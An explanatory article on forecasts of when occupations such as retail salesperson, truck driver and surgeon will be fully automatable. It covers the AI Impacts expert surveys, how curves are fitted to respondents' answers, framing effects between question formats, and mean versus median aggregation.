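# Forecasts of when occupations will be fully automatable

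## What it means to forecast that an occupation can be automated

A forecast of occupational automation is an estimate of when machines will be able to do the work of an occupation, such as truck driving or surgery. Forecasters usually give a probability for a particular year, such as a 50% chance by 2040. Since 2016, researchers have collected these estimates from people who publish AI research, economists, people with a proven record of prediction, and users of forecasting websites. The dates range from a few years away to well into the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about technology and partly because they mean different things by "automation".

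Take the job of retail salesperson. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Retail Sales Workers*, an entry in the US government's careers handbook, retail salespersons held about 4.0 million jobs in 2025. Four separate events could pass for the automation of this job:

- machines can do one of its tasks;
- machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people;
- employers use machines for the job in place of people;
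- the number of people working in the job falls.

A forecaster can think one of these nearly certain by 2040 and another unlikely, without any contradiction.

### Tasks, occupations and O*NET

A task is a single piece of work. An occupation is a recognised kind of job that consists of many tasks and responsibilities. The main American inventory of both is the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It has profiles of 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements. Much of the research on AI and work starts by judging whether a machine could do or speed up the task in each statement.

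O*NET OnLine, the database's website, lists 24 tasks for retail salespersons. Several rely mostly on conversation and knowledge, such as finding out what a customer wants or explaining how to look after the merchandise. Others involve arithmetic and record-keeping, such as working out prices, quoting trade-in allowances and balancing the cash drawer. Many are physical, such as arranging displays, cleaning shelves, wrapping gifts and helping customers try things on. Salespeople also have to watch the whole shop for thieves while doing other work.

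Such a list describes an occupation at one point in time. Release 31.0 of O*NET added or revised task ratings for 205 occupations and "emerging tasks" for 49. A salesperson in 2050 may spend the day on tasks that nobody has yet written down, which complicates forecasts that far ahead. AI Impacts, the research organisation that runs the surveys of AI researchers, dealt with this in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by asking about "present-day occupations".

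### From one task to four million jobs

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines would fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". They told respondents to count a task as feasible once a lab with the best resources would need less than a year to get a machine to do it, if the lab chose to try. The definition set no limit on cost, so a robot that folded clothes that well and that fast would have counted even at fifty times a shop worker's wage.

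Machines can take over many tasks in a shop without replacing the salesperson. In San Francisco, Andon Labs has put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a boutique, Andon Market. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, inventory, pricing and dealings with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent had hired two full-time workers, and that Andon's AI systems still depend on people for physical tasks. Although ordering stock is on the salesperson's list of tasks, Luna has mostly taken over the manager's work, and the people it hired do the salesperson's work.

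Even if every task in an occupation is very likely to be automatable by some year, the whole occupation may not be. Suppose each of the 24 tasks has a 95% chance of being automatable by then. If those chances were independent, the chance that machines could do all 24 would be 0.95 to the power of 24, or about 29%. They are surely not independent, since a better robot hand would help with the shelves, the gift wrap and the fitting room. The right figure is therefore probably between 29% and 95%, but it can't be calculated from the task forecasts alone.

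The same gap affects exposure measures, which score how much of an occupation's work AI can do or affect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine five such measures, all of which treat an occupation as a bundle of independent parts and leave out bottlenecks between them. The agency warns that its categories do not forecast employment or estimate the probability of adoption or the number of workers machines will replace.

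AI Impacts used a stricter test for whole occupations than for tasks. An occupation counts as fully automatable once "unaided machines" could do it better than people and at a lower cost. A sales job therefore doesn't qualify just because an AI assistant lets a salesperson serve twice as many customers. Respondents also had to ignore any part of a job in which being human is an advantage in itself, and AI Impacts gave the example of being accepted as a jury member. A retail equivalent may be advising a customer who wants another person's opinion on a coat, but respondents had to decide such cases for themselves.

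The definition ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Feasibility means that machines could do the work, and adoption means that employers use them for it. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, lists reasons why adoption can come long after feasibility, among them company data scattered across old computer systems, unsettled questions of legal liability and the time it takes to reorganise a workplace. Factories, for example, took more than forty years to rearrange their floors to make the most of electricity.

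Amazon's checkout-free shops are a mixed example from retail. Wahba (2026), in *Amazon is closing its futuristic Go and Fresh stores*, reported in January 2026 that the company was giving up its automated Go shops and its Fresh groceries. Amazon said it had not created a distinctive enough experience for customers with an economic model that would support large-scale expansion (The Washington Times, 2026). Yet other businesses were using the technology in more than 360 locations across five countries. Machines could take payment without a cashier, but whether they were worth the cost depended on the shop. Because the case concerns a single task, it also shows that adoption need not wait for full automatability. A retailer can automate checkout decades before any machine can run the shop floor.

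Employment is even less directly tied to whether an occupation can be automated, because it also depends on how much of the work customers want. Tawil gives a stylised example in which four kiosks, overseen by one employee, replace four cashiers. Three jobs disappear, although the work still needs a person. But if automation makes a product cheaper and customers buy much more of it, a partly automated occupation can employ as many people as before, or more.

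The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of retail salesperson jobs will fall from 3,998,100 in 2025 to 3,984,100 in 2035, a decline of 14,000 that rounds to 0%. This projection reflects shopping habits more than automation in shops. The agency expects online shopping to reduce demand for salespeople, but it also expects many consumers to keep visiting shops and wanting help there. The projection does not imply that machines will be unable to do the job by 2035. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), the agency explains that it assumes technological progress in line with historical experience, and that its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if progress became much faster. It describes the projections as a scenario under stated assumptions, not as a forecast.

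### How a belief becomes a curve

Most people who think about when an occupation will be fully automatable have a range of dates in mind, some more plausible than others. Surveys try to capture this range with a few numbers, usually year-probability pairs. Each pair gives a year and the probability that the occupation will be fully automatable by then.

Dana, a hypothetical respondent, is asked at the end of 2026 how many years will pass before there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that the job of retail salesperson is fully automatable. Dana answers 3, 10 and 25, which means a 10% chance by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2036 and 90% by the end of 2051.

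To get from three points to a probability for every year, an analyst draws a curve through or near them. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that set the shape and the stretch. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the fitting procedure picks the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability. Two adjustable numbers are enough to hit two points exactly, but not usually three. For Dana, a gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 6 years comes close. Its formula is

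F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/6) × e^(−t/6),

where t is the number of years from now and F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by then. It gives 9% at 3 years, 50% at 10 and 92% at 25.

The analyst also uses the curve to infer numbers that Dana never wrote down, such as a 20% chance within 5 years and an 85% chance within 20. Adamczewski points out that the survey's respondents typed figures into boxes and never saw the curves that the analysts later fitted to those figures.

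Dana's median year, the year at which the probability reaches 50%, is 2036. Reporting this as "Dana predicts 2036" would be misleading, because Dana thinks the event is as likely to come after 2036 as before it. On the fitted curve, the most likely time is earlier, around 2032, because the later possibilities are spread over many more years. The 10% year, 2029, may matter more than the median to someone about to sign a ten-year lease on a shop or design a retraining scheme, who needs to know how soon there is a chance worth preparing for. Two people can share a median year of 2036 and disagree sharply about the probability by 2029, so Adamczewski recommends reporting at least two points on a curve.

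An aggregate forecast combines many people's curves into one. Grace and colleagues averaged the individual probabilities at each year. The median year of an aggregate may not match anyone's view. If half of a group gives a 90% chance by 2036 and the other half gives 10%, the average is 50%, though no member thinks the odds are even. In the 2023 survey, the analysts kept people who answered "never" in the average by entering their answers as 100 million years. They discarded answers in which the probability fell over time, because if machines have reached a milestone by 2030, they have also reached it by 2040.

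Dana answered a question in the fixed-probabilities format, in which participants are given probabilities and estimate the years. In the fixed-years format, they are given future years and estimate the probability that the event will have happened by each. For example, in the fixed-years version of AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire, participants estimated the chance that the occupation of retail salesperson would be fully automatable within 10, 20 and 50 years. If Dana's beliefs matched the fitted curve exactly, Dana's answers would be 50%, 85% and very nearly 100%, and an analyst could recover the same curve from them. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one format for the whole survey.

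### The forecasters, and who keeps score

AI researchers made the best-known forecasts of when occupations will be fully automatable. They know the technology, but Grace and colleagues caution that they are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may lack knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's progress. Economists know more about adoption, wages and employment. Tawil cites a survey in which academic economists on average expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 but did not expect dramatically different economic outcomes.

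Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, usually on political and economic questions that are settled within a year or two. Platform crowds are the members of websites such as Metaculus, where anyone can enter a probability and the site combines the entries. Metaculus now has a hub for forecasts of labor automation.

Superforecasters and platform crowds are the forecasters who work under a scoring system. Each tournament or platform question has a closing date and a written rule for deciding the answer, and the organisers score each forecaster once the answer is known. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% receives a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. However, the superforecasters'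 record comes from questions of this kind, and a good score on a question about next year's election is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting when surgery will be automated.

Respondents to surveys of AI researchers and economists ordinarily face no such penalty. AI Impacts promised its respondents anonymity, so they had no public reputation at stake. Other people can still compare the group's answers with later events, but some events are easier to check than others. Employment is easy to check because the government publishes a count. Deciding whether a machine could do a task such as folding laundry takes some judgement, because a lab might be able to build the machine but never do so. Full automatability is the hardest to check because no statistic records what employers could have done with machines they did not buy.

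Analysts sometimes test forecasts of what machines will be able to do against what later happened to the occupations. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), for example, assessed earlier automation forecasts against occupational outcomes from 2019 to 2024. Such comparisons are useful, but a miss is hard to interpret. If an occupation that was forecast to be automatable still has as many workers as before, the machines may not have been able to do the work. They may also have been able to do it, but employers didn't adopt them or customers bought more of what the occupation produces.

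## The surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and a changing group of colleagues run the surveys of AI researchers, called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. They have published results from three rounds, held in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The results of a fourth round seem not to have come out. Replying to AlexChalk's (2025) forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote on 30 July 2025: "Our 2024 survey results should be out soon." In January 2026 the AI Impacts blog listed no results from a fourth round, and its newest post was a Q&A about the survey's methods, dated 31 October 2025.

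The newest answers on record therefore date from October 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for less than a year.

### Who took part

All three rounds went to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, which are the field's main outlets for peer-reviewed work.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey open | 3 May to 28 June | 12 June to 3 August | 11 to 24 October |
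| Authors invited | All from two conferences in 2015 | A random half from the same two conferences in 2021 | All from six venues in 2022 |
| People contacted | 1,634 | About 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 survey, which covered researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. In 2022, AI Impacts used the same two conferences but contacted only half of the researchers who had published there, because another survey team was drawing on the same pool. In 2023, it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR).

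The 2023 survey recruited from more venues, which could have made its results less comparable with earlier years if researchers who published at the new venues had different views. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups within the 2023 sample and found very similar answers. Their dates differed by less than half a year for HLMI and for each of the four named occupations. Their dates for the full automation of labor differed by about six years, which is small for an event that respondents placed in the next century.

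Grace and colleagues offered participants a financial reward in 2016. In 2023 they tested whether payment raised the response rate. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team put the email addresses in random order and offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Participants could take the $50 as a gift card, a prepaid card or a charitable donation. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes.

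The organisers paid respondents partly to reduce participation bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who ignore it. Without payment, researchers with strong opinions about the future of AI might be more likely to respond than indifferent ones. The organisers kept the invitations vague for the same reason, and in 2023 gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". The 2023 invitations also named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could find out more before deciding whether to take part.

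Both research teams compared respondents with people who had not replied, using public information such as academic websites and citation records. In 2016, respondents averaged fewer citations than non-respondents (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Grace and colleagues did not think this distorted the results much, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when a person expected HLMI.

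The 2023 comparison covered 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these traits had no significant association with HLMI forecasts, but respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. The lower response rate in Asia may therefore have made the overall forecast slightly later.

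Enthusiasts do not seem to have dominated the 2023 sample, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive. Still, 85% of those contacted did not answer, and a comparison of job types and citation counts cannot show what they think, because two researchers with identical public profiles may disagree completely about when a surgeon's job will be automatable.

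People who started the questionnaire rarely skipped questions. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. They most often skipped the question about their own job. In the fixed-probabilities format, 9.7% of those who saw the AI researcher question left it blank.

### What the questionnaire asked

Each participant received only part of the questionnaire. In 2023, for example, participants forecast dates for four individual tasks chosen at random from 39, and were randomly assigned either the question about all tasks or a series of questions about occupations. After removing unusable answers, the analysts had 1,714 forecasts for all tasks and 774 for all occupations. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar views on average, so any large difference between their dates must come mainly from the questions.

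High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues adapted the idea from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose definition required machines to match a typical human in most professions. The newer definition is more demanding because it covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

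Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and ..." than people. "Task" here means the whole occupation. The instructions about human advantages and feasibility applied to both the FAOL and HLMI definitions, but only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption".

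In designing the 2016 survey, the team treated the HLMI and FAOL questions as two ways of getting the same forecast. A third way was to ask respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they started working in it, and to extend that rate of progress into the future. In 2023 the median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly than to the 93 years they gave for FAOL.

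Participants who received the occupation questions answered them in a fixed order. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains the original wording of the fixed-probabilities version. That version began with the definition of a fully automatable occupation and then listed truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. It described probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% as a "small chance", a "roughly even chance" and a "high chance". Participants then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and gave dates for that too. The question about all occupations came after that.

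The list gave job titles without descriptions. A respondent had to decide whether a truck driver only drives on the motorway or also secures the load, deals with the paperwork and backs into cramped yards. Two respondents who agreed about what machines will be able to do could therefore give different dates.

### Dates for the four named occupations

In the fixed-probabilities format of AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median answers for truck drivers were a 10% chance of being fully automatable within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. The median answers for the same probabilities were 5, 13.5 and 20 years for retail salespersons; 10, 30 and 50 years for surgeons; and 25, 50 and 100 years for AI researchers, the respondents' own occupation.

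The aggregate forecasts, which draw on both question formats, give similar dates for the first three occupations, reaching 50% in 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespersons and 2053 for surgeons. For AI researchers, the 2017 paper's text and tables give the aggregate only by the region where respondents took their first degree. It was 80 years for Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America, or roughly 2096 to 2140. These times are much longer than the median answer of 50 years, largely because respondents given the fixed-years format put the event much further away.

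Exact forecast dates are harder to give for the 2022 and 2023 surveys because Grace and colleagues plotted the occupations on charts without printing the dates, though anyone can calculate them from the anonymised answers they released. The published results still narrow the dates down. In the 2024 preprint of the same study, Grace and colleagues printed the expected waits for the slowest individual tasks, and one of the 2023 charts orders tasks and occupations together by date. Truck driver falls between two tasks that each had a wait of 12 years, so its date is about 2035. Retail salesperson comes shortly before those tasks. Surgeon comes after the task of solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, which had a wait of 27 years, and AI researcher comes later still.

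The journal article reports that the dates for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while the date for AI researcher was earlier. It also reports that all four dates were earlier in 2023 than in 2022. In the table below, the first three years in the 2016 column are published figures, and the 2022 and 2023 columns give limits inferred from the charts and text.

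| Year of a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | About 2035 or later | About 2035 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | Later than in 2023 | After 2053 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Later than in 2023 | Between 2031 and 2035 |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | Earlier than in 2016, later than in 2023 | After surgeon, before 2116 |

Truck driving is the clearest example of an occupation whose expected wait for automation barely changed between surveys. Respondents in 2016 gave even odds that it would be fully automatable within 11 years, and those in 2023 gave the same odds for about 12 years. For retail salespersons, the wait fell from 15 years to between 8 and 12. The 2016 respondents had expected truck driving to become automatable about four years before retail sales, but the 2023 respondents expected retail sales to come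 first by a small margin.

AI researchers put their own occupation last of the four in every round. One of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey covered a large part of that occupation's work. AI would have to take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, carry out a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with no further human input. In the aggregate forecast, AI had an even chance of being able to do this by 2042. The occupation itself came after surgeon, and therefore after 2053, more than a decade later than the task. Respondents evidently thought the job involved more than producing papers, or they approached questions about jobs differently from questions about tasks.

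The 2016 figures also varied by region. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected retail salespersons to be automatable in 10 years and surgeons in 31, while those with first degrees from North America said 20 and 41. The two groups' estimates for truck drivers differed by less than half a year. The question about all occupations received only 97 responses that year, so if the regions had their usual shares of the sample, each regional estimate reflects the views of perhaps 25 to 30 researchers.

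### The last occupation

In the write-in question, respondents named a job that they thought would take longer than most to become fully automatable. In 2016 the median estimate was a 10% chance that the named job would be fully automatable within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 and a 90% chance within 200.

Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that people named in 2023 into the broad families that O*NET uses. The five largest groups were:

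| O*NET family | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 91 |
| Life, Physical, and Social Science | 77 |
| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media | 39 |

Respondents most often chose the family that contains their own profession. There are at least three possible explanations. They know from daily experience how hard their work is, and may know less about the difficult parts of nursing or plumbing. They had also just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have brought that job to mind. Or they may have been right, since people may have to keep doing AI research until machines can do everything else. The categories alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

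None of the five groups consists mainly of manual work. This is a little surprising given the same survey's forecasts for physical tasks. Respondents expected machines to take 17 years to learn to install the electrical wiring in a new house, longer than for most of the other 38 tasks.

Labor is fully automatable only when every occupation is, so a respondent who has just given 100 years for mathematicians cannot consistently give 60 years for all occupations. The 2016 answers roughly fit this logic. The median was 100 years for the last occupation, and for all occupations AI Impacts lists a median of 90 years, while the 2017 paper lists 100. The medians can differ because the middle answer to each question may come from a different person. Both figures suggest that the forecast for all occupations depends heavily on the job that a respondent thinks will be hardest to automate.

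### Dates for all tasks and all occupations

For HLMI and FAOL, Grace and colleagues printed the years from all three rounds.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 (or 2136) | 2164 | 2116 |
| Forecasts of HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
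| Forecasts of FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The journal article gives the 2016 FAOL median as 2136 in the text and 2138 in a table. The discrepancy probably comes from the original 2017 paper, which gave the wait as 120 years in its abstract and 122 years in its main text. Counted from 2016, those waits end in 2136 and 2138. The 120-year figure is probably rounded from 122, and the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the forecast. AI Impacts also first reported the 2022 HLMI median as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after changes to the code and data cleaning.

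In every survey, the median forecast year for all occupations was later than the one for all tasks, by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

The 2022 survey's median date for FAOL, 2164, was unusually late compared with 2138 in the 2016 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. The median moved 22 years earlier from 2016 to 2023, less than half the 48-year drop from 2022 to 2023. The 2022 figure is also less reliable than the 2023 one because it comes from only 202 forecasts, some of them for dates centuries away.

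Between 2016 and 2023, the year with a 10% chance of FAOL moved from 2036 to 2037, and the year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2025 to 2027. The 50% years moved earlier, and for HLMI the gap between the 10% and 50% years shrank from 36 years to 20. Respondents in 2023 were less inclined than those in 2016 to think that these milestones would take until late in the century, but they did not think early arrival was more likely.

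The 2023 respondents forecast earlier dates than the 2022 respondents for 21 of the 32 individual tasks that appeared in both surveys, and later dates for 11. On average, the dates moved one year earlier. But of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and 3 had earlier ones.

### Which changes were larger than chance

Different people answered in different years, so the forecasts would have shifted somewhat even if opinion in the field had not. Grace and colleagues tested the changes from 2022 to 2023 with Yuen's test, which compares averages after discarding the most extreme answers. This keeps a few answers such as "1,000 years" from distorting the comparison. They ran the test only on answers in the fixed-probabilities format, so the results describe about half of the sample.

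The test compared the forecast number of years until there is a 50% chance that an occupation will be fully automatable. A positive number in the table means the wait was shorter in 2023. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there had been no real change. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Question | Years by which the wait shortened | Confidence interval | p-value |
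|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 | 0.91 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 | 0.04 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 | 0.006 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 | 0.007 |
| Last occupation named | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 | 0.03 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 | 0.005 |
| All tasks (HLMI) | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 | Below 0.001 |

The forecast for the occupation of AI researcher shifted by about 22 years, the most of the four named occupations. The confidence interval is wide, and the true change in opinion could plausibly have been 10 years or 30, but it was very probably not zero. For truck drivers there was no detectable change in the forecast wait, and an unchanged wait implies a slightly later date because the second survey took place over a year after the first. But the aggregate forecast for truck drivers, which includes both question formats, moved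 earlier, so the safest reading is that opinion on truck driving changed little.

The result for surgeons is the weakest of the significant ones, with a p-value just below 0.05 and an interval that nearly touches zero. Grace and colleagues ran 39 of these comparisons, counting the individual tasks, and about two would fall below 0.05 by chance even if no opinions had changed. Respondents chose the last occupation themselves, so the wait for it could have shortened because people in 2023 named different jobs, without any change in their views about a particular job.

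The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys, may explain the pattern. A researcher who had spent a year watching a language model write code might well revise the outlook for AI research but not for lorry driving. The task forecasts give this explanation mixed support. The expected wait for a machine that could write a New York Times bestseller fell by about six years, one of the clearest changes among the tasks. But the expected wait for a machine that could prove publishable mathematical theorems, which is also work done with words and symbols, did not change. These are single pieces of work, and respondents may have thought about them differently from whole careers.

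The tests compare only the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The only published evidence for a change since 2016 is the aggregate dates, and the 2016 dates for occupations come from fewer than a hundred people. The date for truck drivers moved from 2027 to about 2035, which is probably too large a change to dismiss, because respondents in all three main regions had put the date between 10 and 13 years away in 2016. The change for surgeons is less certain, because the regional forecasts in 2016 ranged from 31 to 46 years.

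## How question format and statistical method move the dates

The 2047 date for HLMI combines forecasts from two groups of researchers who were asked the question in different formats. In the 2023 survey, 875 people answered in the fixed-probabilities format, and their aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years. Another 837 answered in the fixed-years format, and their aggregate forecast reached 50% after 34 years. Grace and colleagues had assigned people to the formats at random, so both groups should have held much the same views about AI. The 17-year difference is therefore a framing effect, and it is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023.

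The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Comparisons between the 2022 and 2023 surveys are fairly safe, because each split its respondents about evenly between the formats. Even the 34-year wait was shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022, so the format cannot explain the shift towards earlier dates.

The gap between the two question formats already appears in the answers people typed, so curve fitting did not create it. According to Adamczewski, the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50% chance. In the fixed-years format, the median probability was 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years.

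### Retail salespersons in both formats

Adamczewski also plotted the raw answers for retail salespeople. In the fixed-years format, the median probability for 2043, 20 years after the survey, was 50%. In the fixed-probabilities format, 20 years was at the 85th percentile of answers for when the probability would reach 50%, so the same forecast was later than most.

The later dates show the same pattern. The median probability for 2073 was 90% in the fixed-years format. In the fixed-probabilities format, even the respondent at the 85th percentile gave a date well before 2073 for a 90% chance.

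Question format is only one source of disagreement. Among people who answered the same question about 2043, the middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 90%, and the middle 70% ranged from 10% to 98%.

Grace and colleagues report the format effect without explaining it. People asked to name a year for a "small chance" may start with a low number, such as five years, and then choose the other two numbers to fit. Or people asked to put a probability on "within 10 years" may choose a low one out of caution. An experiment that varied the order of the questions or the years listed could test both explanations.

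Katja Grace replied to the survey's critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The first of the most serious weaknesses Grace listed was that experts' predictions are inconsistent and often change with the framing of the question. Grace replied that such sensitivity is not uncommon and that the team deliberately looks for it. Seemingly minor wording choices changed the answers in early rounds, so the team kept all the versions in later rounds and highlighted the differences in its reports. The team also tested questions by having trial respondents say aloud what they thought each one meant.

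Asking in two formats exposes the problem, but combining the answers doesn't remove it. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions. If one format pushes nearly everyone's dates later, or the other pushes them earlier, the combined date is correct only if the two errors balance. The journal article on the survey is more direct about this than the *FAQ*, and treats large framing effects as evidence that even the aggregate answer to a particular question may not be an accurate guide.

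### From three answers to a curve

Analysts cannot directly average a probability from one format with a number of years from the other, so they first have to convert each person's answers into a full curve of probability over time. The curves also let them compare surveys, because "within 20 years" meant 2042 in one survey and 2043 in the next. Even within the fixed-years format, respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations but for 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI. The 40 was a mistake in an early survey that the team kept for consistency.

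Grace and colleagues cleaned the answers before fitting and averaging the gamma curves. For example, when a respondent had typed the calendar year "2033" instead of a number of years, they changed it to 10.

The fitting step loses some information because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, the shape and the scale. Suppose a respondent, Omar, gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 100. Omar thinks machines will probably be able to do the job soon, but that if they can't, the obstacle may last for generations. Only one gamma curve passes through Omar's first two points, with a shape of about 4.5 and a scale of about 2.4 years. That curve reaches 90% after about 18 years instead of the 100 Omar gave.

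The analyst therefore needs a rule for choosing the least bad curve. Grace and colleagues used squared error:

L = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the respondent's probability and qᵢ is the curve's probability for the same year. For Omar, the curve through the first two points matches the answers at 5 and 10 years almost exactly but gives practically 100% at 100 years, where Omar said 90%. Its total error is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Any gamma curve that came much closer to the third point would miss the other two by more, so minimizing squared error produces a curve without Omar's long tail.

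In one of the real cases Adamczewski found, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The respondent's odds were 9 to 1, and the curve's were roughly 7,000 to 1, or 777 times higher. By squared error, this miss is no worse than that of a curve that gives 60% where the respondent said 50%.

Adamczewski argues for a different rule, the log loss:

L = −Σ [pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)]

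The log loss is lowest when the curve matches the answer, and it rises steeply when the curve makes an event near-certain that the answer rated only as probable. With natural logarithms, fitting 99.98% to an answer of 90% adds about 0.53 to the loss, whereas fitting 60% to an answer of 50% adds only 0.02. Minimising the log loss produces a compromise between the three points. Under squared error, the worst fits matched two points and missed the third, always the 10% or the 90% point.

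Adamczewski estimates that squared error gives extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. Yet switching to log loss hardly changed the aggregate forecast. Neither did replacing the gamma distribution with other standard families, such as the Weibull, or with flexible curves that Adamczewski designed to pass through all three points exactly. This is probably because most of the gamma fits were already acceptable. The 2047 date therefore probably doesn't depend much on the choice of the gamma distribution.

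The dates for all occupations warrant more caution. Respondents in the fixed-years format gave no probabilities for years after 2073, and their median answer for full automation of labor by 2073 was 10%. The published 50% year is 2116, so for about half of the sample, the part of the curve that determines this date is extrapolated. Different families of curve may extrapolate in much the same way, but their agreement is not further evidence of what the respondents believed.

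### The mean and the median of the curves

The method of combining the curves has a much larger effect. Adamczewski replaced the mean probability at each year with the median, the middle value when the respondents' probabilities are ranked.

The mean and median of two numbers are always equal, so an example needs at least three respondents. Dana, the hypothetical respondent from earlier, gave a 50% chance of automating the retail salesperson's job within 10 years. Two more respondents, Priya and Tomas, give a 50% chance within 5 years and 50 years respectively. All three have gamma curves with a shape of 2, and their scales are 3 years for Priya, 6 for Dana and 30 for Tomas.

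| Years from now | Priya | Dana | Tomas | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 1% | 24% | 20% |
| 10 | 85% | 50% | 4% | 46% | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 85% | 14% | 66% | 85% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% | 100% |

The median is Dana's curve, because Dana's estimate is always the middle one. The mean is higher than the median at first, when Priya's estimate raises it, and lower later, when Tomas's estimate lowers it. The two methods give similar 50% years, about 10 years away by the median and 11 by the mean. But the median rises from 20% to 80% between years 5 and 18, while the mean does so between years 4 and 42.

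Adamczewski found the same pattern in the survey data for HLMI, full automation of labor and all four named occupations. The median curve always started below the mean curve and later rose above it, which made the group look more certain about the timing.

Whether the median or the mean is better depends on what the forecast is for. Suppose 40% of researchers are 99% sure that machines will be able to do a job by 2035, and the other 60% put the chance at 1%. The median is 1%, and the mean is about 40%. Someone planning a retraining scheme would want to know about that large minority, which the median doesn't reflect. But with the mean, a few people with extreme views can keep the curve from ever approaching 100%. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience, since it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the middle probability at each year or the middle year at each probability,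 and reports "very low" confidence that this choice is an improvement.

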